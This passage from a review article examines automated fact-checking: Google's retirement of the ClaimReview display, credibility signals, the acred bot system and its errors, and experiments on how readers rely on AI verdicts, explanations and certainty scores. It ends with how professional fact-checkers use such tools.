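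For years, ClaimReview was most visible in Google Search, where a result for a fact-check showed the claim and the verdict. In June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would phase out this display and six others because people did not use them much. Google confirmed that September that the display was gone. The company said the change would not affect how pages rank or the use of the format outside Search.

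The ClaimReview format is still in use. Google's *Latest documentation updates* records that in September 2025 the company deleted its instructions for five of the retired formats, not including ClaimReview. In August 2026, Google's *Fact Check Tools API* still described one service for adding ClaimReview code to a website and another for searching fact-checks. The search service uses the same data as Google's search tool Fact Check Explorer. Google will continue to maintain that tool, according to beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, a repost of an article from the publication Indicator.

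Google and the fact-checkers disagree about how much the change matters. Poynter (2025) reported that a Google spokesperson called it a "minor cleanup" and said tests had found no effect on traffic to fact-checking pages. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) cites more than 120 million views of fact-checks in the EU during six months of 2024. Both can be right, because someone who read the verdict in the search results may have had no reason to click. Removing the verdict could leave traffic unchanged even though that person no longer sees it.

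Full Fact later found that Google was showing a misleading extract from one of its fact-checks. The article was about a rally organiser who had wrongly claimed that police put attendance at three million, when they had estimated 110,000 to 150,000. For one search, Google displayed a passage from deep in the article, which made it look as if the march had been about the Iraq war and had drawn more than a million people. Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here's how* (2025) reports that 10–15% of the searches in a small survey gave the impression that the charity had reached the opposite conclusion. It does not give the number of searches or a comparison from before the change, so the survey can't show how much of the problem the change caused. Full Fact also has an interest in the outcome, because it publishes fact-checks and helped to promote the format with funding from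 Google.

Fact-checkers were publishing slightly fewer tagged articles even before Google's announcement. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025), a yearly count by the Duke Reporters' Lab, found about 38,000 in the first five months of 2025, down from 40,500 in the same months of 2024. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects, about 4% fewer than a year earlier, but did not repeat the count of tagged articles, so the effect of Google's decision on the supply of ClaimReview data is unknown.

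The Indicator article, whose author had worked on ClaimReview at Google, argues that language models made the change inevitable because a search engine that can read prose no longer needs labelled fields. This is partly right, since a good language model could probably work out that "mostly true in the specifics" belongs somewhere above the middle of a scale. But it can't recover information that a detector never recorded, such as the evidence behind "fake, 0.88". Software can also pick the wrong passage from an article that states its conclusion clearly, as the rally example shows. Full Fact still adds ClaimReview code to its articles, and Poynter reports that some fact-checkers use the format to supply information to chatbots.

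### Credibility signals

ClaimReview is used to share finished verdicts. Srba and colleagues recommend also sharing the smaller observations that a program or a person can use to reach a verdict. They call these observations credibility signals. Examples include a biased tone, a logical fallacy or a claim that fact-checkers have rejected. One program detects the signals, and another combines them into a credibility score.

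The separation lets a search engine use the signals to rank pages and lets readers look at them directly, like the nutrition label on food. Signals also remain useful when nobody can establish whether a claim is true, because "this article cites no sources" can be correct whether the claim is true or false. Srba and colleagues expect this approach to be more accurate and to generalise better than detection with a single label, but they present that as a potential benefit, not a measured one. They also found no agreed list of signals and no standard scales for credibility, so signals from two programs can be as hard to combine as two verdicts.

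The most ambitious attempt to list credibility signals describes more than 200 of them and comes from the Credible Web Community Group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Avilés Podgurski, Zaczynska and Rehm (2022), in *Evaluating Web Content Using the W3C Credibility Signals*, tested 23 of these signals, including spelling errors, clickbait headlines, words in capitals, links to other websites and a named author. They combined the signals by assigning weights, without training a model for the task.

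Some signals have an exact definition. For readability, the researchers used the Coleman–Liau index:

CLI = 0.0588L − 0.296S − 15.8

L is the number of letters per 100 words and S is the number of sentences per 100 words. Any program would calculate an index of 10.4 for a text with 470 letters and 5 sentences per 100 words. Counts of spelling errors depend more on the program, although the paper gives spelling errors as an example of a signal that different systems can measure consistently. The researchers' spelling checker mistook so many names and British spellings for errors that they had to filter its results heavily. A program with different filters would count different errors, even if it used the same name for the signal.

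The combined score correctly classified 63% of items as real or fake news. On a five-point credibility scale, it was right 28% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Most of the 23 signals describe writing style, so the system has the same weakness as a detector that learns style as a shortcut. Its advantage is that anyone who doubts a score can look up which signals lowered it.

### Linked Credibility Reviews

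Denaux and Gomez-Perez designed a format that covers automated verdicts as well as human ones. They call it Linked Credibility Reviews, and each review has four parts, written as

⟨d, r, c, p⟩

- d is the item under review, such as a sentence, an article, a tweet or a website.
- r is the credibility rating, from −1 (not credible) to 1 (credible).
- c is the confidence in that rating, from 0 to 1.
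- p is the provenance, which records the author of the review and the evidence it used. The evidence can include other reviews.

A claim with strong evidence on both sides could have r = 0 and c = 0.9, while a claim for which the program has no evidence could have r = 0 and c = 0. A detector that returns one number would give 0.5 in both cases.

Provenance also helps a program avoid counting the same evidence twice. If three programs rate a claim as false and all three rely on the same PolitiFact article, there is only one independent judgement. A program that receives only the three labels can't detect the overlap, but with the provenance it can trace all three reviews to that article.

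Most of the format reuses Schema.org. ClaimReview covers only the accuracy of claims, so Denaux and Gomez-Perez defined a more general credibility review. They added a field for confidence and a way to name a program as the author, since authors in Schema.org were meant to be people or organisations. They also added a type for ordinary sentences, because programs often can't tell whether a sentence is a factual claim.

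#### Three kinds of bot

The reviews come from small programs, or bots, which can run on different organisations' computers and request reviews from one another. Denaux and Gomez-Perez built a set of these bots called acred.

**Lookup bots** convert existing human judgements into the format. One searches a database of 45,000 ClaimReviews. For example, PolitiFact rated a claim about Ford moving production to Mexico the equivalent of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the conversion is linear, this rating becomes r = 2 × (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) − 1 = −0.5, which fits acred's description of the claim as "mostly not credible". The other bot retrieves ratings of websites from services such as NewsGuard.

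**Linking bots** extend those judgements to new sentences. One has 40,000 sentences from news sites and gives each sentence its website's rating, with less confidence. Another compares a new sentence with all the sentences already reviewed and gives it the rating of a close match.

**Decomposing bots** split an article or a tweet into parts, such as its sentences, the pages it links to and the website that published it. They request a review of each part and give the whole item the rating of its least credible part.

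#### How a rating passes from one sentence to another

The bot that compares sentences uses two neural networks. The first turns each sentence into a vector and measures the similarity between vectors on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity alone isn't enough, because "Garlic cures the flu" and "Garlic does not cure the flu" have similar vectors. The second network therefore assigns a stance, which is "agree", "disagree", "discuss" or "unrelated". For a new sentence i and a reviewed sentence j,

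rᵢ = rⱼ × polarity(stance)

cᵢ = cⱼ × revised similarity

The polarity is −1 if the new sentence disagrees with the reviewed one, and 1 otherwise. The revised similarity is the similarity adjusted for stance. This adjustment can lower it if the sentences are unrelated or one merely discusses the other. If several reviewed sentences match, the bot keeps only the result with the highest confidence.

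Suppose the database contains "Garlic cures the flu" with a rating of −1 and a confidence of 0.9, and someone posts "Eating garlic gets rid of the flu". If the stance is "agree" and the revised similarity is 0.85, the post gets a rating of −1 × 1 = −1 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. The rating is correct because the post repeats a false claim.

The next table keeps the revised similarity at 0.85 and shows what happens when the stance is wrong.

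| New sentence | Correct stance | Stance assigned | Rating | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating garlic gets rid of the flu | Agree | Agree | −1 | 0.765 |
| Eating garlic gets rid of the flu | Agree | Disagree | +1 | 0.765 |
| Garlic does nothing against the flu | Disagree | Agree | −1 | 0.765 |
| Garlic sales rise in the flu season | Unrelated | Agree | −1 | 0.765 |

A single wrong stance can make a false sentence fully credible or a true one not credible at all, even when the confidence is high. Denaux and Gomez-Perez, in one of their tests, treated a review as "not verifiable" if its confidence was 0.7 or lower, and all four results would be above that threshold. Even the correct stance may not prevent the last error, because if the bot labelled the sentence about sales as unrelated, it would still have to lower the revised similarity to 0.78 or less to bring the confidence down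 to 0.7.

The rule for whole articles makes such errors more common, because one sentence rated as not credible is enough to give the whole article a low rating. Suppose an accurate article has 20 sentences, and the bot has a 3% chance of wrongly rating each one as not credible. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.46, so the system would give nearly half of such articles a low rating.

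### How well acred worked

Denaux and Gomez-Perez tested acred on three datasets without training it on any of them. They had fine-tuned its two neural networks only on general collections for measuring similarity and stance.

#### Political claims

The CLEF'18 test set has 139 claims from political debates and speeches, each labelled "true", "half-true" or "false". The official measure is mean absolute error, the average number of grades between a system's answer and the label. Acred's error was 0.6835, compared with 0.7050 for the previous best system, from a team in Copenhagen.

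Over 139 claims, those figures amount to total errors of 95 and 98 grades. A lead of three grades is too small to show that acred is the better system, and acred did slightly worse than the Copenhagen system when all three labels counted equally (0.6990 against 0.6746). Acred's result is still notable because it performed about as well as a system that had used the competition's training data.

A revised version, acred⁺, lowered the error to 0.6475. The errors and the published accuracies together show how many answers were off by one grade and how many by two.

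| System | Mean absolute error | Correct | Off by one grade | Off by two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acred | 0.6835 | 65 | 53 | 21 |
| acred⁺ | 0.6475 | 53 | 82 | 4 |
| Copenhagen | 0.7050 | 60 | 60 | 19 |
| Random answers | 0.8345 | 50 | 62 | 27 |

The revised version has the lowest error but gets only three more answers right than random guessing would. Its judgements are less extreme, so more of its ratings probably fall into the wide "half-true" band, which is never more than one grade from the correct label. This is useful if the main concern is to avoid calling a true claim false. The original version is better for finding out which of the three labels applies.

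#### News articles

The second test used 528 real and 420 fake articles from the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet. Acred's accuracy was 0.586, whereas calling every article real would give 0.557. It rated half of the real articles (264) as highly not credible.

Denaux and Gomez-Perez examined 26 of these 264 errors. In 13 of them, the stance network wrongly labelled an unrelated pair of sentences as "discuss" or even "agree". In another seven, it correctly labelled the pair "unrelated", but the confidence was still above the threshold. The stance network had been right 92% of the time on its own test data, but some stances were much rarer than others in that data, so it could have reached 92% while often being wrong on the rare ones.

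Acred also made the opposite error, rating 29 fake articles as highly credible. In 16 of these cases, it had matched the article to sentences on Snopes, a fact-checking website, without finding the site's verdict. Snopes has to repeat false claims in order to refute them. Because acred gives a sentence the rating of the website where it appears, a false claim quoted on Snopes could look credible.

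The revised version reduces ratings and confidence when an article's review depends only on its website, or when a matched sentence is unrelated or merely discusses the topic. On the same articles, accuracy rose to 0.716, compared with 0.654 for the better of two trained detectors. Denaux and Gomez-Perez chose the changes after studying acred's errors on those articles, so this is not an independent test. The trained detectors were also tested on only a fifth of their data, because the rest was needed for training.

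The F1 score reported for the revised version, Acred⁺, is also inconsistent with its precision and recall. The paper gives an F1 score of 0.713, but the precision of 0.674 and recall of 0.601 it reports imply 2 × 0.674 × 0.601 / (0.674 + 0.601) = 0.635. At least one of the three reported figures must be wrong or follow a different definition. The better trained detector had an F1 score of 0.681, so whether Acred⁺ beats it depends on which F1 score is correct.

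#### Tweets

The last test used 250 tweets with six labels, from "credible" to "not credible" plus "not verifiable". The revised version labelled about 70 tweets correctly, an accuracy of 0.279, compared with 0.167 for random guessing. The labels were difficult for people too, as the seven raters who converted the original fact-checkers' verdicts into these labels reached only moderate agreement. Still, a system that mislabels more than 70% of tweets is not ready to label them for the public, and Denaux and Gomez-Perez acknowledge that its excessive scepticism prevents real-world use.

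Acred could also find some of the test claims in its own database, since many datasets draw on the same pool of published fact-checks. Denaux and Gomez-Perez estimate that this happened in a low single-digit percentage of cases. These matches are legitimate because Acred is meant to look up earlier fact-checks, but success on such claims doesn't show how it would handle a new falsehood.

### Provenance as an explanation

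These accuracies are weak evidence about the format, because a different set of bots could use the same four-part reviews and perform much better. A stronger reason to use the format is that people can trace a wrong verdict back to its source. Each acred bot fills in a sentence template with what it matched and where the rating came from, and includes links. The links lead from the verdict on a tweet to the matched sentence, and from there to the fact-check.

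One tweet in the paper compares the EU with Nazi Germany. Acred rated it not credible because it "agrees with" a claim, rated false by PolitiFact, that the Democratic Party's platform resembles the Nazi one. The explanation shows that the fact-check concerns a different comparison. In another example, acred rated a question about reducing dependence on foreign oil as not credible because it resembled a false claim about drilling. A question isn't true or false, and the explanation makes the mistake obvious. A reader given only "fake, 0.88" would have had to research the subject to discover either problem.

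Denaux and Gomez-Perez used the same records to trace most of the errors they examined to one bot, which they then adjusted. They also found verdicts that count as correct in an accuracy score but have incorrect explanations, because acred had matched an unrelated sentence and reached the right label by luck.

Provenance faithfully explains which steps led to a verdict, because the bots record the steps they actually carried out. It doesn't explain what a neural network does within a step. The record can show that the stance was "agree", but not why the network produced that label.

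A shared confidence field doesn't give every bot's numbers the same meaning either. Acred's 0.765 is a confidence, which may come from a hand-written rule, multiplied by a similarity score. Nobody has shown that ratings with a confidence of 0.765 are right 76.5% of the time. If another organisation's bot calculated confidence differently, the rule that keeps the most confident review would favour whichever bot tended to give higher numbers. Developers would have to test each bot's confidence scores against known answers before combining them.

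A public format also lets unreliable authors publish reviews, since anyone can use it. For its former display of fact-checks, Google required fact-checkers to have a corrections policy and cite primary sources, and it excluded political campaigns and parties. A network of bots would need similar rules, because provenance shows who wrote a review but not whether that author is reliable.

Denaux and Gomez-Perez wanted their system to help the general public, but they did not test the explanations on users. So it is unknown whether an ordinary reader would follow the links and notice a bad match, or simply trust the verdict more because it has links.

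## How automated verdicts and explanations affect lay readers

A reader who sees "fake, 0.88" next to a post about garlic and flu can't tell from the label whether the post resembles the detector's training texts, what the 0.88 measures, or what evidence would show that the verdict is wrong.

Certainty scores can also mislead readers who take them literally. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues showed people an automated verdict that a claim about windmills was false, "with 31% certainty". The only other possible verdict was "true", so a reader could reasonably conclude that the claim was probably true. But the researchers calculated certainty from entropy, which measures how evenly a model divides its probability between the two verdicts. If the score is one minus the entropy in bits, 31% certainty means the model gave "false" a probability of about 82%.

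Over-reliance means accepting an automated verdict when it is wrong. An experiment can measure over-reliance only if it includes wrong verdicts, because developers want readers to accept correct ones.

### Three findings traced to their sources

In their 2025 interview study of fact-checkers, Warren and colleagues cited three experiments, mostly with lay people, and concluded that existing explanation techniques are "at best, ineffective and, at worst, misleading". The papers reporting those experiments support only part of that conclusion.

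*XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (Lim and Perrault, 2023) reports that, in one experiment, neither word-highlighting nor example-based explanations changed people's belief in news or their willingness to share it, but the explanations made people over-rely on wrong predictions. The study recruited 180 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant rated 12 political news items, half of them true, and saw an automated verdict on each. A control group of 30 saw only the verdict. Five other groups of 30 also saw a mock-up of an explanation, which showed either word importance in the style of LIME, SHAP or attention weights, social media comments, or excerpts from other news articles. The three word-based displays used the same scores and differed only in how they presented them.

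On a four-point scale of agreement with the verdict, the SHAP group averaged 3.49 and the control group 3.24, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The attention group averaged 3.21, so the design of a display can affect agreement even when its content doesn't change. Willingness to share ranged from 2.04 to 2.29 on a five-point scale, with no significant differences between groups, although a study with groups of 30 could miss a moderate effect.

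Lim and Perrault don't show over-reliance. They report no wrong predictions, and they calculated agreement by comparing people's ratings with the actual truth of the news, which works only if the verdicts were always correct. They interpret a narrower spread of scores as reliance. The standard deviation was 0.39 for LIME and 0.44 for SHAP, compared with 0.57 for the control group. People may have relied on the explanations, but the spread may also be narrower because scores close to the maximum of 4 have less room to vary.

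Another of the three experiments, by Linder and colleagues (2021), found that example-based explanations did not make people more accurate at judging claims. Participants also had to learn to predict the system's output. According to *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024), more detailed explanations helped them understand the system but took more time and attention.

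Schmitt and colleagues ran the remaining experiment, which Warren and colleagues cite as evidence that free-text explanations help lay people but not journalists. In it, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judged eight news items before and after seeing a truthfulness rating from a simulated AI system. The ratings for two of the items were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the rating. Another also saw highlighted passages and a readability grade, and a third saw a short explanation that people had written to represent what an ideal system might produce.

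With AI help, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.82, which is less than one extra correct answer in eight, and journalists' accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.89. These figures combine all three groups, including the one that saw no explanations, so they reflect the effect of AI help in general. The evidence that free-text explanations help is indirect. Crowdworkers who saw them did not differ significantly from journalists in accuracy (p = 0.32), but neither did crowdworkers who saw only the rating (p = 0.06). With eight to ten journalists per group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect on journalists.

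Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), a later analysis of the same experiment. Explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful to participants but did not consistently improve their accuracy. Median accuracy was highest with free-text explanations, but accuracy also varied more from person to person.

Crowdworkers followed the AI's two wrong ratings more often than journalists did, but less often than they followed its correct ones. Always following the AI would have given them an accuracy of 0.75. They averaged 0.82, or 6.56 correct answers out of eight. At most six of those could come from correctly rated items, so crowdworkers must have rejected at least 28% of the wrong ratings. Schmitt and colleagues chose one clearly true and one clearly fake item for these errors, which probably made them easier to catch than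 a real detector's mistakes.

Some experiments had more encouraging results. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2021), Mohseni, Yang and colleagues trained four real detectors and found that explanations helped people adjust their trust to the limits they perceived in a model. But according to Schmitt and colleagues, the explanations did not improve performance on the task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Epstein and colleagues in which a general explanation of how an AI labelling system works made people less willing to share false articles but did not increase their trust in the labels.

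Readers' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them. In *Explanation Preferences in XAI Fact-Checkers* (2022), Lim and Perrault found that 22 participants clearly preferred detailed, written explanations that resemble ordinary fact-checking. A language model can easily produce that kind of explanation for a wrong verdict.

### When the explanation is wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model's explanations help people judge claims. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims from a dataset of claims written to fool people. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, received ten Wikipedia passages per claim and explained whether the claim was true. It judged about 78% of the claims correctly. The table shows the crowdworkers' accuracy, with 16 people in each row.

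| What people saw | Claims the AI judged correctly | Claims the AI judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| AI explanation | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| AI arguments for both sides | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Passages and AI explanation | 0.87 | 0.43 |

Overall, people were almost equally accurate with explanations (74%) and passages (73%), and explanations took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But on claims the AI got wrong, people with an explanation did worse than people with no help.

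Whether explanations are worth having therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If it judges a share *a* of claims correctly, people's overall accuracy is

a × R + (1 − a) × W

where R and W are the two figures in the relevant row. Explanations beat passages if

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

which means that *a* must be above about 0.70. If a system's accuracy dropped to 55% on a new topic, readers with explanations would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 68% for readers with passages. These are rough estimates from small groups, and people might trust the system less if they noticed that it was getting worse. Many of the detectors in cross-dataset tests fall below 70%, however, and the reader gets no warning when that happens.

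*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on belief in news, with a representative sample of 2,159 people in the US. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw no fact-checks, another saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, a third could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, and a fourth saw fact-checks by humans. The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed.

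Human fact-checks raised readers' discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which was not significant. ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It labeled four true headlines false, and belief in them fell by almost 13 points.

The gap between human and AI fact-checks probably comes more from their quality than from people's attitudes to AI. Human fact-checks helped mostly by raising belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT could rarely confirm. A current model that can search the web would probably confirm many more.

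### Why people accept wrong verdicts

Readers can accept a verdict in seconds, but to check it they have to find and read evidence. Those who know little about the topic can still judge the explanation, for example by whether it is clear, detailed and supported by quotations. But a language model can write a clear and detailed explanation for a wrong verdict as easily as for a right one.

Participants' comments in Si and colleagues' experiment fit this account. They often said they accepted an explanation because it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones.

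When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave the same two places in its explanation. Readers could spot that mistake without knowing anything about Hughes. Stronger models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining errors harder to notice.

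Long text can also be impractical to check. In the experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), language models argued for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation and the newest models wrote about 2,580, while participants wrote about 120.

People also need feedback to learn when not to trust a system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. The first four conversations gave the model a good or bad record, and the fifth tested whether people still followed it.

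| Feedback after each conversation | Persuaded by a model with a good record | Persuaded by a model with a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. The task was not fact-checking, and a model instructed to defend wrong answers is an extreme case. But the condition without feedback is closer to a news reader's situation, since news readers rarely find out whether a verdict was correct. Jones and colleagues also found that conversations were much more persuasive than simply stating the answer, so a short label next to a post may mislead fewer people than a chatbot.

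### Showing uncertainty

Showing readers how certain the system is might keep them from over-relying on wrong verdicts. The main experiment in *Show me the evidence* tested this with 208 people and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model. Each person saw eight claims, each with a verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could open, and chose to use the AI's prediction or do more research. Half the predictions were wrong. People accepted 73% of the correct predictions and 36% of the wrong ones.

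The certainty score influenced whether people accepted a prediction. They accepted 63% of predictions with certainty above 50% and 47% of those below it. But the score gave no information about which predictions were correct, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that high certainty was equally common among right and wrong predictions.

A certainty score can reduce over-reliance only if the system is less certain when it is wrong. The way a fine-tuned detector calculates its score does not ensure that the score will be lower on unfamiliar texts.

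Explaining the uncertainty in words did not clearly help either. Some participants saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, produced with Sun and colleagues' phrase-pair method. They accepted 32% of wrong predictions, compared with 39% for people who saw an ordinary explanation of the verdict and 36% for those who saw neither. These differences were not significant, and some participants found the uncertainty explanations confusing.

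Earlier work cited in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduce over-reliance. However, careful wording can also obscure a correct message. In the paper's own study, crowdworkers rated a statement's accuracy from 1 to 5 before and after reading a language model's response to it. Most of the ways the models pushed back, such as indirectly or by mixing disagreement with agreement, did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate.

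### Showing the evidence, or both sides

A system can also present arguments for and against a claim and leave the verdict to the reader. In Si and colleagues' experiment, this raised readers' accuracy from 0.35 to 0.56 on the claims that GPT-3.5 had judged wrongly, but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.73 on the claims it had judged correctly. By the formula above, presenting both sides leads to higher accuracy than a single explanation only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, and at that rate presenting both sides lowers readers' accuracy by about six points.

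The loss occurs because the model can also generate convincing arguments for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers. GPT-3.5 correctly ranked him fifth in its argument against the claim, but in its argument for the claim it repeated that he ranks third and attributed this to Wikipedia, and some readers believed it.

Giving readers the evidence itself avoids this problem if they read it. In earlier studies, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to sources. In *Show me the evidence*, where the documents were on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Written explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Participants who weren't given an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55–57% for those who were.

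Every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the evidence reduced over-reliance. In Si and colleagues' experiment, adding passages to a wrong explanation raised accuracy from 0.35 to 0.43, which was not a significant improvement.

Readers also need to know where evidence comes from. The researchers left out source names to avoid bias, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. In a summary of *Beyond Transparency*, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD notes that users often asked for information about source credibility, dates and citations.

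### Letting the system abstain

Giving an "unsure" response instead of a verdict can make readers more likely to believe and share false headlines. DeVerna and colleagues found that when ChatGPT gave such a response to a false headline, belief in the headline rose by 9 percentage points and willingness to share it rose by 10. The result is uncertain because there were only two such headlines.

The wording of ChatGPT's unsure answers may be part of the problem, because they often began with "It is possible that", which a reader could take as mild support. A plain "no evidence found either way" might work better, but the experiment did not test it. Forcing ChatGPT to choose between "true" and "false" was not a solution, because it did not improve the model's overall accuracy.

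Showing no verdict could also mislead readers. Lim and Perrault cite a 2019 paper by Pennycook and colleagues, which found that putting warnings on some false headlines made headlines without a warning seem more accurate. Readers could similarly assume that the system had checked a post without a verdict and found nothing wrong.

### Making the reader judge first

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make them think about the evidence instead of just accepting the answer. Two of the experiments already did this. In Schmitt and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers rated each item before seeing the AI's rating, but still followed wrong ratings more often than journalists did. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, participants answered every question and stated their confidence beforehand, but without feedback,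 the model with a bad record still persuaded them 48% of the time.

Judging first is therefore not enough to prevent over-reliance. It could still reduce over-reliance, but neither experiment tested this, since neither included a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. Judging first may help most when the reader already knows something about the topic. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants had been very confident in their first answer.

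### From paid tasks to a news feed

All of these experiments were short. Lim and Perrault's took about 15 minutes, and *Show me the evidence* took about 30. None of them can show whether people become more careful or more trusting after months of using the same system.

The researchers also selected the claims and decided how often the AI would be wrong. Half the predictions were wrong in *Show me the evidence*, a quarter in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment, and apparently none in Lim and Perrault's. People who see that half the verdicts are wrong may become more suspicious than they would be of a system that is usually right.

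Participants were also paid to make a decision about every item, while people scrolling through a feed don't have to decide anything. The task's design can also change what people pay attention to. In early trials of *Show me the evidence*, volunteers had unlimited time to decide whether claims were true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and asked participants whether to use the AI's prediction, which shifted attention to the AI. The 36% acceptance rate for wrong predictions comes from this second version.

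The range of countries is narrow too. Lim and Perrault recruited only in the US, as did DeVerna and colleagues, while *Show me the evidence* recruited native English speakers from six countries. In their 2025 interview study, Warren and colleagues note that such experiments almost always involve lay people from a few Western countries. Results could differ where people have more or less trust in news organisations or in AI.

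The experiments also did not measure how readers respond when a detector that has worked well on familiar topics starts to fail on a new one, which is the situation that matters most for a fine-tuned detector. Lim and Perrault used simulated systems, as did Schmitt and colleagues, while Si, DeVerna, Warren and their respective colleagues used general language models.

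## Who uses these systems, and what keeps the public from using them

Outside experiments, fact-checkers, platforms and ordinary readers can decide for themselves whether to use an automated tool and what to use it for.

### Fact-checkers use tools to search, not to decide

Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents in June and July 2024. Each described, step by step, how they had checked a recent claim. They used AI at every stage, but each tool did one narrow job.

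| Stage | Tools in use | What fact-checkers wanted to know about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | Social media monitoring, a Full Fact tool that picks claims out of live debates | Usually nothing |
| Finding evidence | Programs that estimate a photo's location or spot automated accounts, chatbots that search uploaded documents | Why a document is relevant and how reliable its source is |
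| Reaching a verdict | Detectors of AI-generated images, audio and video | The evidence, the steps, the causes of uncertainty and the training data |
| Writing up | Chatbots for editing and summaries | Whether readers could repeat the steps |

People wanted explanations more when a mistake would be more serious. A tool that suggests a useless claim wastes a few minutes, and fact-checkers can use several such tools side by side. A Nigerian journalist had worked out that the debate tool tended to flag figures and words such as "highest" and "lowest", and could judge its suggestions with only this rough theory.

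Most of the fact-checkers were sceptical about letting a program decide whether a claim is true. They made a partial exception for AI-generated media, because they could no longer rely on their own eyes. Even then, several ran the same file through more than one detector. The scores did not help them much, and one Polish fact-checker asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare 70% would make him more sceptical, but "70% sure because" would help if the reason were, for example, that a report's author had often had papers retracted, which a fact-checker could then check.

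Fact-checkers also want their readers to be able to retrace every step, from the database to the page number. Three preferred free tools partly because readers can't repeat a check that requires a paid subscription. The fact-checkers looked for primary evidence such as court documents and official statistics, while many automated systems retrieve news articles or Wikipedia. When no document settled a claim, they contacted an expert. A program could help with that only if it identified what evidence was missing.

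They disagreed about how faithful an explanation had to be to the tool's inner workings. Three would have welcomed one that was easy to pass on to readers even if it did not match those workings. Another worried that the tool might invent its account of how it reached the verdict.

The interviews involved ten volunteers, so they can't establish how common these habits are, and they took place before the current generation of AI agents. But they show what else a detector that returns "fake, 0.88" would have to provide before these professionals would rely on it.

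### The journalists' trial

Warren and colleagues support the fact-checkers' scepticism by citing an earlier trial. They say journalists in that trial found 59% of claims correctly classified and 58% of the retrieved evidence relevant, but the trial's own results are less favourable. Miranda, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) describe the trial in *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room*. Eleven BBC journalists entered 67 claims into a system that searched a collection of news articles. For each claim, the system returned up to 15 sentences, labelled each one "supports", "refutes" or "other", and gave an overall verdict. The table shows how often the journalists agreed with the system, broken down by the label it assigned.

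| What the journalists judged | Supports | Refutes | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence is relevant | 71% | 69% | 49% | 59% |
| Label on the sentence is correct | 48% | 27% | 70% | 58% |
| Overall verdict on the claim is correct | 56% | 26% | 31% | 42% |

Both figures that Warren and colleagues cite describe the 488 evidence sentences, not the claims. The paper's abstract and introduction give the figures in opposite order, which may have caused the confusion. The system's verdict was right for only 42% of claims, or about 28 of the 67.

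The developers trained the classifier on FEVER's Wikipedia claims, but the journalists used it on news. Some of the errors may therefore come from the change of domain, although the trial had no Wikipedia claims for comparison. The journalists still called the system helpful for fact-checking. Relevant sentences can save a journalist time even when the verdict is wrong, which fits how the ten fact-checkers used their tools five years later.

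### What platforms automate

*SoK*, the survey by Xiao and Mayer, describes platform moderation as still heavily manual, with users reporting posts and moderators reviewing them. It cites a former head of trust and safety at Twitter (now X), who wrote in October 2023 that no automated misinformation detector generalised.

Programs are better suited to helping people decide what to look at. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) lists tasks that software can support, including picking out claims worth checking and matching new claims with earlier fact-checks. Matching is useful because false claims recur, and a person can quickly see whether two sentences make the same claim. Ranking claims for review is safer still, because a poor ranking delays a review but does not label anything false.

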